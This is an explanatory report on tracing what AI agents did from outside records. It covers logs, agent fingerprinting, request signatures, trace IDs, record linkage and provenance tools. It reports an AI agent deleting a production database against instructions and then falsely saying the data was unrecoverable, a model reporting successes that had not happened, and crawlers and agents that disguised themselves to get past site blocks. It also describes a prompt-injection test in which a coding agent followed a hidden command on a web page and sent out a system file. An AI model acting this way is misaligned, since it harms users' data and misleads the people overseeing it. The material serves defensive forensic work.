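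CDNs usually pass the visitor's IP address to the origin in an extra header, which the shop can choose to log. A visitor can put false addresses in that header before the request reaches the CDN, so the investigator should trust only the part that the CDN added.

The shop may not have the CDN's log, since some CDNs offer request-by-request logs only on more expensive plans, or only after a customer turns them on. An empty origin log is therefore poor evidence that an agent never opened a page the CDN could have cached. It is better evidence for pages that need a login, such as an order history, because sites normally configure CDNs not to cache those.

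Agents can also get a page's text without contacting the site. A search tool may give the model a copy that a crawler collected weeks earlier, so neither the CDN nor the origin has a log entry from the time of the agent's run. When Fayolle and colleagues sent agents to their own test sites, they ruled this out by turning off caching and putting a newly generated identifier in each page, which the agent had to send back with a form. An agent that returned the right identifier had used the live page.

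### Requested, delivered, rendered, read

"The agent accessed the page" can mean several things, each requiring different evidence: the agent's software requested the page, the site delivered it, a browser rendered it (turned the code into a visible page), or the page's text reached the model.

Any log line tied to the agent shows that it made a request, even if the server refused it with a 403. As evidence of delivery, the line should have status 200 and a size that matches other complete copies of the page. If other visitors with the same browser received 18,342 bytes and the agent received 4,096, the connection probably broke partway. A full-size response shows that the server sent the page, but the client may not have received it. A later request can show that it did if the client could have made that request only after reading the page, for instance by following a link containing a number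 the server had just generated. The 304 in the example is similar evidence, because a browser checks whether its copy is current only if it already has one.

A record of delivery doesn't establish which text the agent received, because a site can serve different pages to different visitors at the same address. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a malicious site could recognise AI agents by their traits and show them a page that people never see. The access-log lines for the two versions could differ only in the response size they record. An investigator who suspects this needs a copy of the response, or at least a hash of it.

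A browser that renders a page usually leaves several log lines, because it also requests the page's images, style sheets and scripts, and some scripts send a report back to the site. A simple fetching program downloads only the page's code. Fayolle and colleagues give ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages during a conversation, as an example of a fetcher that may run without a browser. Missing image requests don't prove that a fetcher made the visit, because a browser may have cached the images. A report from a script is better evidence that a browser loaded the page, since a program that can't run scripts won't normally send one.

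A fetcher can pass a page's text straight into the prompt without rendering the page. A browser can also render a page that only partly reaches the model, because the harness may cut long pages to save space, have another model summarise them, or send a screenshot of only the part on screen. If the shop's refund rule is near the bottom of a long page, even complete logs don't show that the rule reached the model.

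The prompt, whether from the agent's trace or the model provider, is the best evidence that a page's text reached the model. Without the prompt, an investigator can look at what the agent did next. If the agent quotes a sentence that existed only on that page, the text almost certainly reached the model. Submitting a form that contains an identifier from the page is weaker evidence, because a browser can send back a hidden form field that the model never saw.

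### Recognising an agent from its traffic

A site operator can start with the user agent field to check whether a visitor is an agent. This catches agents that send an accurate value, but any program can send a false one. An agent may therefore be logged as Chrome, or as ChatGPT-User when it has no connection to OpenAI.

Network addresses are harder to fake, because the reply has to reach the machine that asked for the page. Several AI companies publish the address ranges their crawlers use. A request from one of these ranges is good evidence that it came through that company's machines, but a request from outside them is only weak evidence that it didn't, since the company can rent machines elsewhere.

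A TLS fingerprint helps identify the software that opened an encrypted connection. The client first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The contents and order of the list depend on the software, and a tool called JA4 condenses them into a short code. If a request is labeled as Chrome but its code matches a Python library, the label is probably false. The fingerprint can't distinguish a person using Chrome from an agent that controls the same version of Chrome. When a site uses a CDN, only the CDN receives the client's first message, so the origin server can't record the fingerprint itself.

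Scripts on the page can collect a browser fingerprint, a combination of details such as fonts, screen size and plugins. They can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Bot-management services combine data like these into a score for each request. Cloudflare's score runs from 1 to 99, and a low score means the visitor is probably a bot. The score is a software estimate, so an investigator should also ask what data it was based on and which version of the software produced it.

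In *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang and Vekaria tested some of these methods on visits whose source they knew, by having people and seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post on a forum. Browser fingerprints were of limited use when several agents shared the same one. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the agents from people and from one another. The researchers' detector recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one.

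Seven agents is a small sample. A detector that misses a third of all agents would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all seven if they were chosen at random. The detection count also leaves out how often the detector flags a person as an agent. If agents make only a small share of visits, even a low rate of such errors can mean that most flagged visitors are people, the same problem that affected the detectors of agent commits.

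Fayolle and colleagues ran a larger test between January and May 2026, using 12 tools, six of them AI web agents, on nine protected sites. Some agents got past every protection, including puzzles meant to stop bots, so passing such a puzzle is not evidence that a visitor was human. Yet the researchers could distinguish all the agents from people, and from one another, by combining network, request and browser clues. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot, probably because changing only some of a browser's details produces combinations that no real browser has.

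In both studies, the researchers chose and set up the agents. In an investigation, the visitor may be an agent that no one has fingerprinted, or a newer version of a known one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which also tries to attribute visits to particular agents, points out that an agent's behaviour on a site depends partly on the user's prompt. A fingerprint learned from shopping tasks may therefore work less well when the same agent fills in a tax form.

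### What a signed request proves

Web Bot Auth lets an agent's operator sign requests. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. A signed visit works like this:

1. The operator creates a private key and a public key and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website.
2. Before the agent requests a page, the operator's software writes a short text containing the parts of the request it wants to protect, such as the shop's domain name. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, the key's identifier and a label for Web Bot Auth. It may also add a nonce, a random value for one-time use.
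3. The software signs this text with the private key. It sends the signature in one header, the list of protected parts in a second and the location of the key directory in a third.
4. The shop or its CDN fetches the public key, rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired and, if it keeps a list of nonces, that nobody has used this one before.

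If the check succeeds, someone with the operator's private key signed those parts of the request. This is much stronger evidence of the operator than a user agent field, but the investigator needs to read the list of signed parts. Some signatures cover little more than the shop's domain name. They would be valid on a request for either the returns page or the checkout page, so they can't prove on their own which page the agent requested. Unless the shop checks nonces, someone who captured the headers could also attach them to another request to the same shop until they expire. An operator can prevent this by also signing the method, the full page address and a hash of any submitted data.

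The signature doesn't normally identify the session, because a company can use one key for all its agents. It can do so if the operator gives each session its own key or includes a session number in the signed data. The signature also doesn't identify the user or show what they asked for. The site may know the customer from a login, and for a purchase, a signed mandate may show what they approved.

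Like the sending time of any request, the signing time also puts an upper limit on how far the shop's clock was ahead of the operator's.

An ordinary access log omits all three signature headers. A CDN may record that the signature check succeeded, but repeating the check later requires the headers, the signed parts of the request and the public key the operator was using on the day of the request.

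A missing signature is weak evidence that an agent did not visit. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing requests in August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). Other agents don't identify themselves at all. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon makes this complaint about Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon still began blocking Muse in September 2026, so it presumably could recognise at least some of the traffic another way.

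### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Perplexity runs an AI service that answers questions using web pages. In the summer of 2025, some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still use their pages after they had blocked its two declared clients, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. These customers had also disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site does not want bots to visit. Compliance with that file is voluntary.

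Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks on Perplexity's declared clients worked. It then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, put content on them, barred all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared clients there too. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these domains, Perplexity gave details of their content.

According to Cloudflare, the other client that visited the pages identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and when it was blocked it switched to other addresses, sometimes on other networks. Cloudflare said it found the same client on tens of thousands of domains, making 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared client. Cloudflare recognised the client by "a combination of machine learning and network signals", which its post didn't describe further.

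Perplexity disputed this in statements that thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report* reproduces. It said that its agents fetch pages only when a user makes a specific request, and that Cloudflare had attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only "occasionally".

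The first reply is about what to call the visits. The fetches may well have been "user-driven", since Cloudflare's staff asked the questions, but the site had still refused them.

The second reply is about attribution, for which the test domains are much better evidence than the daily totals. Perplexity's answers contained the content of the test pages, which its system could hardly have guessed. A visit alone would prove little, because certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue for new websites, and scanning programs monitor those lists. Cloudflare also reports that when it blocked the undeclared client, the answers became less specific and lost details from the original pages, which is good evidence that the undeclared requests had been supplying the text.

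No such experiment supports the figure of 3 to 6 million requests. That figure depends on an undisclosed fingerprint, and a fingerprint of BrowserBase's browsers could match traffic from every customer that uses them. Perplexity could therefore be right about most of that traffic even if Cloudflare is right about the test domains. The natural way to find out would be to check BrowserBase's records of which customer started each browser.

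Cloudflare, which sells bot protection, ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no further visits from other clients. This is some evidence that ChatGPT made no undeclared visits, because almost nobody knew about the site and there was little other traffic to hide them.

### An agent in the user's own browser

The methods above work best when an agent runs on its operator's machines. Some agents instead run inside the user's open browser, so their requests come from the user's home IP address and carry the user's cookies and that browser's TLS fingerprint.

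Suppose a customer logs in to a shop at 20:55 and looks at two lamps. At 21:02 she asks the browser's agent to find a cheaper one, and at 21:06 the agent orders the wrong model. The shop's log records the same account, IP address, session cookie and browser throughout. It can show which pages the browser requested, but not that the agent took over at 21:02.

If the shop's scripts recorded mouse movements and typing, a sudden change in either at 21:02 would suggest an agent. A change in speed would be weaker evidence, since people also click quickly when they know what they want. The browser history on the customer's computer may list the same pages without showing who opened them.

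A signature would help, but the browser's maker can't safely put one private key in software that millions of people install, because any of them might extract it. The maker would have to sign the requests on its own servers or give each installation a separate key.

The agent's vendor may hold the best evidence. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that when a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. If Perplexity keeps a record of these exchanges, the timestamps would show when the Assistant was working, and the screenshots would show which parts of each page it captured.

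A list of page addresses would be less useful. A proposed class action filed on November 27, 2026, alleges that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page, even after users had turned off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the allegation. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, the complaint alleges this happened even when users hadn't opened the Assistant. If so, the list could show that the browser visited a page, but not whether the Assistant or the user opened it.

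### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began with purchases that Perplexity made for its users in late 2024 through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025). Amazon could connect those orders to Perplexity through the accounts. Comet used the customers' own accounts, so Amazon could no longer make the connection that way.

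The letter says that Amazon identified the Assistant's activity in early August 2025, though Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed the block. Amazon sued in November.

Presenting Comet as Chrome is weak evidence of concealment. PPC Land's *perplexity fights back amazons hacking claim targets regular browser users* notes that Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source software that also powers Chrome. Other Chromium browsers, such as Brave, also use Chrome's name in the user agent field. The release of a new version within a day is stronger evidence, if Amazon's account is right. Amazon's logs could show when the blocked traffic resumed, but Perplexity's code history and internal messages would be better evidence of why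 it changed Comet.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered a temporary ban on the Assistant's use in customers' Amazon accounts. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whatever the customers had allowed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

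On appeal, the companies disagreed about what the path of the requests meant. Perplexity said that its computers never entered Amazon's systems, because Amazon sent pages to the user's browser and the screenshots travelled separately. It compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a saved address. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

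The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Perplexity on August 4 and lifted the ban. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the court considered the user to be the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court limited its ruling to the evidence before it. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the decision in place on September 10.

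Access logs can test this kind of factual claim. If the Assistant works only through users' browsers, Amazon's logs should show each customer's requests coming from that customer's usual IP addresses. If Perplexity's servers also contacted Amazon, the logs might show many customers' accounts being used from a few IP addresses at a cloud company. A shared office network or a privacy service can produce the same pattern, so it would need checking.

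Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied more on contract law than on hacking law. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that, in Constantin's words, "its own servers contradicted". At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

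The latest ruling came by December 1. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim generally assumes the alleged facts are true, so Amazon still has to prove what Perplexity's software and servers did.

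## Linking an agent's tool calls to outside records without a shared identifier

An investigator who has an agent's trace and a payment processor's log must work out which log entry belongs to which tool call. This is easy if both records contain the same unique number. Large companies have assigned numbers to requests inside their own systems since the 2000s, but these numbers rarely reach another company's records. Without a shared number, the investigator has to combine weaker clues and estimate the chance of a wrong match.

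### How a shared number works

One Google search can involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who notices a slow search may not be able to guess which of them is responsible. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to solve this. Dapper gives each incoming request a random trace ID, and code libraries used by nearly all of Google's programs pass the ID along with every further request. Each unit of work, called a span, has its own ID and contains the ID of its parent, the span that started it.

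Suppose an agent's refund tool calls a refund service, which calls a fraud check and then a payment gateway. In a system like Dapper, the spans from all these programs contain the same trace ID, so an investigator can find them with one search. The parent IDs show that the refund service called the payment gateway, so the investigator doesn't have to work that out by comparing clocks.

Sigelman and colleagues describe "black-box" methods, which use statistics to infer which messages belong together and need more data to be accurate than methods that use a shared ID. An investigator without a shared ID has to make similar inferences, often with data from only one incident.

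Google built Dapper mainly to understand slow services, and its first version recorded only about one request in 1,024. In a test on a web search system, recording every request increased the average response time by 16 percent. The engineers argued that a small sample was enough because a notable pattern on a busy service will appear thousands of times. But an agent may delete a database only once, and a sample of one in 1,024 would almost certainly miss the deletion.

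### The traceparent header

A request can keep its trace ID outside one company's programs only if other companies' software uses the same format. Google (2019) explains that it helped design a prototype web header because developers needed to trace requests through components they didn't control, such as managed cloud services. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, then took over the work. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) gives this example of the main header:

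`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Field | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version, 00 | 2 characters | The version of the format |
| Trace ID, beginning 4bf92f | 32 characters | The number for the whole chain of requests |
| Parent ID, beginning 00f067 | 16 characters | The caller's number for this request, which a tracing service replaces before it calls the next one |
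| Flags, 01 | 2 characters | 01 means the caller may have recorded the request, and 00 means it didn't |

A flag of 01 doesn't guarantee that anyone kept a record. A second header, tracestate, can hold an entry for each tracing system the request has passed through, which may help show its route.

The trace usually breaks where a request enters another company's systems. W3C's tracing standard allows a service to restart the trace with a new ID. One reason is privacy, because a shared ID lets the receiving company work out which requests belong to the same transaction. Another is security, because a stranger could send forged IDs that collide with real ones, or mark every request for recording and increase the company's tracing bill.

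If the service logged the incoming trace header before replacing it, its staff can still search for the original ID, but an ordinary access log doesn't include this header. The agent's side may also not have sent one. A harness with tracing can add the header to its own requests, but a download command the agent runs in a shell normally sends its request without it.

A matching trace ID is strong evidence of a link, but the caller supplies the ID, so an agent that can read it could attach it to an unrelated request.

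### Common formats for agent records

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common vocabulary for tracing data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. A span for invoking an agent can include IDs for the agent, the conversation and the model's response. The response ID is particularly useful because the model provider may have the same ID in its records. The span omits the messages unless someone opts in to recording them.

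These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development" and, according to its notice *Moved*, had moved them to a separate repository by mid-2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository had no official release as of August 21.

Changes in OpenTelemetry's vocabulary can make a search miss records. One revision, listed by the database company Greptime (2026), renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry asks makers of existing software not to switch to the new version by default, so two agents at one company may use different names for the same field. An investigator should search for both names. Some agents already follow much of the newer vocabulary. The monitoring company Honeycomb notes that Claude Code fills in the conversation ID and the tool's name itself.

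The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a convention for carrying the W3C values in a tool call's `_meta` field. Its official Ruby library passes them through unchanged, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. For a trace ID to reach an outside service's logs this way, the harness has to put it in the tool call, the MCP server has to copy it into its own request, and the service has to log it. If any of these steps fails, the investigator needs another join key.

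### Substitutes for a trace ID

This table lists the usual substitutes, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Join key | What a match shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request number returned by the service | The tool call and the log entry concern the same request | The harness may not have saved it |
| Idempotency key | Both concern the same intended operation | Several attempts can share one key |
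| Hash of the content | The agent sent exactly the bytes that the service received | Two agents can send identical files, and a change of one space breaks the match |
| Credential issued for one run | The request came from that run, unless somebody copied the credential | It doesn't show which tool call was responsible |
| Distinctive parameters, such as an unusual amount or a misspelled note | The same rare value appears in both records | Another agent or an employee may have handled the same case |
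| Time and network address | A request came from the right place at about the right moment | Many unrelated requests may fit |

Which keys are strongest can depend on the circumstances. If a run called the payment processor only once, the run's credential identifies the call as well as a request number would. Weak keys can also identify a call when combined. A run may have issued 40 refunds, and several employees may have dealt with customer 4812, but that run probably refunded that customer only once.

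A company can create its own join key before anything goes wrong. Many services let the caller attach a note or reference to a payment, a ticket or an uploaded file. If the harness writes the tool call's identifier there, the service will store it with the record.

### A refund with 5,000 candidates

Often only the weakest keys are available. Statisticians had a similar problem linking health or census records for the same person despite misspelled names and wrong birth dates. In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter published a general theory of this kind of matching, which is called record linkage.

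One method of linking records starts with two probabilities for each clue: how often two records agree on it when they describe the same event, and how often they agree on it when they don't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the clue is useless, and a high ratio means agreement is good evidence of a match.

Suppose an agent's trace shows a $40 refund, but the harness didn't save the request number. The payment processor's log has 5,000 refunds from that period. The investigator picks one that matches the trace on amount, time (after clock correction) and network address.

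| Clue | Chance of agreement if this is the agent's refund | Chance of agreement if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Corrected time | 0.95 | 0.002 | 475 |
| Network address | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |

If the clues are independent, the investigator can multiply the ratios:

99 × 475 × 3 = 141,075

This doesn't mean that the odds of a match are 141,000 to 1. Before looking at the clues, the odds that a given record was the right one were only 1 to 4,999. Multiplying these starting odds by the combined ratio gives the final odds:

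141,075 / 4,999 ≈ 28

The odds are therefore about 28 to 1 in favour of a match, or a probability of about 97 percent.

Counting records gives the same answer. On average, the 4,999 unrelated refunds would produce about 0.03 chance matches on all three clues (4,999 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 0.30). The right refund has a 0.85 chance of matching on all three (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90), about 28 times that average.

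A mismatch also has a likelihood ratio. The address differs in 10 percent of true matches and 70 percent of other records, so a different address divides the odds by seven. A record with the same amount and time but a different address would have odds of only about 1.3 to 1 of being the true match.

Fellegi and Sunter's method accepts a link, rejects it, or leaves it undecided for a person to review. The thresholds depend on how serious a mistake would be. Odds of 28 to 1 may be enough to decide which log to request next, but they are poor grounds for accusing someone of stealing money.

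An investigator can estimate the probability of an accidental agreement from the log, for example by counting how many refunds were for $40. The best source for estimating how often true matches agree is other tool calls from the same software that still have their request numbers. Those numbers make the links certain, so the investigator can count how often the times and addresses agree.

The calculation also assumes that the log contains the agent's refund. If the trace may be false, or the request may have failed, the starting odds should be lower. If there is an even chance that the refund is in the log, the final odds fall to about 14 to 1.

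If two outside records match an agent's refund call equally well, each has at most a 50 percent chance of being the right one, because only one of them can be. The investigator should therefore check every candidate before accepting a match.

### When the clues overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent both among the true matches and among the unrelated records, and in agents' logs they often aren't.

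Suppose the refund happened at 3 a.m., when no employees were working and nearly all the shop's requests came from its agents' shared address. That address appears on 30 percent of unrelated refunds across the whole log, but on 90 percent of those at the right time. Once the time matches, the address adds no evidence, because it matches as often for unrelated refunds as for the right one. Its ratio is therefore 1 instead of 3, and the final odds fall from 28 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

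Now suppose the shop had cancelled a concert that evening, and its agents were refunding everyone who had bought a $40 ticket. About 10 unrelated refunds have the right time. If half of these are for $40, about five match on both time and amount. Nine in ten of those also have the right address, which leaves about 4.5 unrelated refunds that match on all three clues. The agent's refund still has a 0.85 chance of matching on all three. The odds are now about 5 to 1 against any one of the matching records being the agent's refund, although the clues and their separate probabilities are the same as before.

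The investigator can avoid this mistake by counting the records that match all the clues. If five match, more evidence of the same kind won't separate them. The customer's account number or the order number might separate them, because the ticket refunds would have different ones.

### When one tool call leaves many records

In the refund example, one tool call produces one outside record, but a call can also produce many records, and several calls can produce a single record.

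Retries often cause one tool call to match several outside records. Suppose a payment processor's log has identical refund requests at 14:02:10, 14:02:11 and 14:02:13, and the first two ended in errors. The lengthening gaps suggest an automatic retry, since many programs wait longer after each failure. The model provider's log can help confirm this. If the model had issued a new call in response to an error, the harness would have had to send it the error and wait for a new response. So if the provider received no request from that run between the first refund attempt and the last, the model didn't issue the later attempts in response to the errors. It could still have issued all three refund calls at once, in which case its earlier response would contain three tool calls.

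Pagination also produces several records for one tool call. If an agent asks for all 950 of a shop's orders and the service returns 100 at a time, the agent's software makes 10 requests. Later requests often include a marker from the previous response, so an investigator can put them in sequence without timestamps. If the log is complete and contains only seven of these requests, the agent received at most 700 orders, even if it claimed in its final message to have checked all 950.

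Some commands set off dozens of requests to different services. Installing a software package, for example, can download many other packages it depends on, but the trace contains only the installation command. An investigator can match the downloads to the command by running it again in a test environment and comparing the resulting requests with those in the outside records. Package versions change, so the lists may differ slightly even if the match is right.

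Software can also combine several tool calls into one outside request. An agent might make ten tool calls that each add a name to a mailing list, and its software might upload all ten names together. Dapper handled such batches poorly because a span has only one trace ID. According to Sigelman and colleagues, when a program groups several traced requests into one operation, only one of them appears responsible for it. An investigator who searched for any of the others might wrongly conclude that the operation never happened. Comparing the contents of the batch with all recent tool calls would avoid this mistake.

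An investigator should also match the records as a group rather than one at a time. Suppose an agent made $40 refund calls at 10:00:00 and 10:00:03, and the processor recorded $40 refunds at 10:00:02 and 10:00:05. The times have been corrected for clock differences, but the correction could be wrong by three seconds. The 10:00:02 record is the nearest to both calls, but it can belong to only one of them. If the agent waited for the first result before making the second call, the records must be in the same order as the calls, so the first call matches the 10:00:02 record and the second matches the 10:00:05 record, with a delay of two seconds each time.

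After this matching, some outside records may not correspond to any tool call. Another program may have used the agent's credentials, the trace may be missing a call, or the agent may have started a script that acted later. Investigators can sometimes use records from the agent's own computer to tell which of these happened.

### Working backwards through a computer's records

An operating system can record which program opened a file, started another program or connected to a server. Suppose another company's server received a file from the agent's computer at 14:06, and no tool call in the trace explains the upload. The computer's records contain these events:

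| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:01 | The harness starts a shell, a program that runs typed commands |
| 14:02 | The shell writes script A |
| 14:03 | A text editor writes file B |
| 14:05 | The system's scheduler starts program P, which reads script A |
| 14:06 | P connects to the outside server |
| 14:08 | P reads file B |

Backtracking, a method that security researchers introduced in 2003 to investigate break-ins, reads the log backward from a suspicious event and lists anything that could have affected the event or something already on the list. If the event is an upload, the list starts with process P, which made the connection. The method then adds script A because P had read it, the shell because it had written script A, and the harness because it had started the shell. It also adds the scheduler, which started P. It leaves out file B because P read it too late to affect the upload.

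The result is a set of possible causes, which can be very large. A program that has read 100 files might depend on any of them. Many shells also read a history of earlier commands when they start, so each session seems to depend on every session before it. In one of the first tests, a computer that researchers had left open to attackers recorded 1.2 million events in a day. Working backwards from one altered program reduced these to 9,825. The researchers then hid files that no program had changed, a few files that many programs share, and some minor helper programs. This left 28 events. Hiding the shared files is risky because an attacker may have used one of them.

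Agents make the problem worse because a harness is one long-running program that may read hundreds of files and web pages. If it deletes something in the afternoon, the deletion could depend on anything it read that morning. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that records of this kind treat a whole session as a single item, so they can't show which exchange with the model led to the deletion.

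### Tying system events to the model's responses

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine the computer's records with the agent's messages to and from the model. Their software uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It copies outgoing messages just before encryption and incoming ones just after decryption, so the agent's own code doesn't need to change. It then links each system event to a model response using three clues:

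- The agent's program, or one that it started, caused the event.
- The event came soon after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the page visit to the upload, and merged them into 37. A second AI model read the merged events and rated them a probable attack.

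AgentSight slowed three coding tasks, each run three times, by an average of 2.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together "definitively establish" cause and effect, but they report only case studies and don't measure how often the links were right. The time clue should work less well when several agents receive responses within the same half second. If these agents also run inside one program, the first clue can't separate them.

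AgentSight follows only the agent's program and the programs it starts, and its time window is short. It would probably miss program P in the example above, because the scheduler started that program minutes after the model's response. The scripts that agents left running in the July 2026 incident present a similar timing problem.

Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe to follow such delayed actions. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe assigns the exchange a number. Any program the agent starts inherits the number. If a program with the number writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the number to the file, and a program that later opens the file receives it too. In the example, the number would pass from the shell to script A and then to P, even if P ran the next day.

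Bao and colleagues tried this on two cases. In one, an agent set up a scheduled job that opened a network connection an hour later. In the other, an agent wrote an instruction into a file, and a separate session later read and followed it. AgentLoupe traced each back to the exchange that had caused it. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it could not have done so, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

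In a comparison on ordinary coding tasks, AgentLoupe added 4.5 to 8.0 percent to completion time, and AgentSight added 1.7 to 4.5 percent.

AgentLoupe can still produce too many links, as backtracking did in 2003. If a numbered program writes to a file that many others read, its number can spread to programs unrelated to the agent. The software limits this by starting a new number at each independent prompt and recording its connection to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it creates false links or misses real ones.

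Correctly matching a tool call to a system event on the agent's computer traces a request only to the point where it left the machine. The investigator still has to find the request in the outside server's log, but the computer's records can provide better clues than the trace. A tool call may have lasted 40 seconds, while the system event can show when the connection began to within a fraction of a second. The event may also include the port number, which the computer assigns to each connection and reuses later. If the outside server also logged the port, and no router changed it on the way, the time, address and port together will usually identify a single connection.

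All of this works only if the monitoring software was already running before the incident. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to stop the software or delete its log. The 2003 system reduced that risk by running the monitored computer as a virtual machine and writing the log outside it. An intruder who took over the virtual machine's operating system could still act without being tracked, but normally couldn't erase existing log entries.

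## Agent incidents of 2025 and early 2026 in which outside records corrected the account

After an incident, people usually ask the agent what it did long before anyone compares log entries. Users did this after two widely reported database deletions, one at SaaStr in July 2025 and one at PocketOS in April 2026. Both users came to believe that recent data was permanently lost, but recovered it from a copy the agent hadn't destroyed. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the AI model's reports to the attackers included successes that hadn't happened. No victim has published records that would let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

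### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent several days building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts the apps its agent builds. On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted the app's live production database, although he had told it to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

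When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). It also told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore the data because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback on July 19 and it worked, according to a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

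The agent had claimed that no earlier version of the data existed, so a single restored copy proved it wrong. A failed rollback would have been weaker evidence for its claim, because Replit might have had another copy. Replit's documentation also contradicted the agent. The Stack points out that the quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

The copy probably came from Neon, which hosted Replit's development databases until December 2025. SaaStr's app used a single database for both development and live data. Neon explained in May 2025 that it typically kept up to seven days of changes and that Replit could rewind a database to any moment in that period. That was two months before the deletion, so the link to Lemkin's recovery is an inference. Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", which may mean only that he started the rollback himself.

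A history like this can also show when rows were deleted. The investigator opens a copy of the database as it stood halfway through the seven days and checks whether the rows are there. If they are, the deletion came later, and the investigator next checks a copy from the middle of the second half. Twenty such checks narrow seven days to less than a second, provided that the rows disappeared only once. Neon can create these copies almost instantly because it doesn't duplicate all the data. Nobody seems to have published such a result for SaaStr.

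But rolling back can destroy other evidence. Replit warned in its guide that a rollback also discards the conversation with the agent since the chosen checkpoint, so a user who rushes to recover deleted data may lose the working copy of the agent's account of the deletion. Saving the conversation first avoids this, as does previewing the old version, which leaves the live app unchanged. Lemkin had posted screenshots of some of the agent's messages, so those survived regardless.

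Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that the agent had deleted data from the production database. His statement is better evidence than the agent's confession, because Replit ran the systems involved, but his post contained no log or command. He promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV, but Replit doesn't appear to have published one. So the exact command, when it ran, and whether the rollback lost any genuine work remain unknown.

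Lemkin later told Fortune, confusingly, that he shouldn't have relied on the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and that he would have found it was wrong if he had challenged it. Since Masad confirmed the deletion, Lemkin probably meant the agent's claim that it was permanent.

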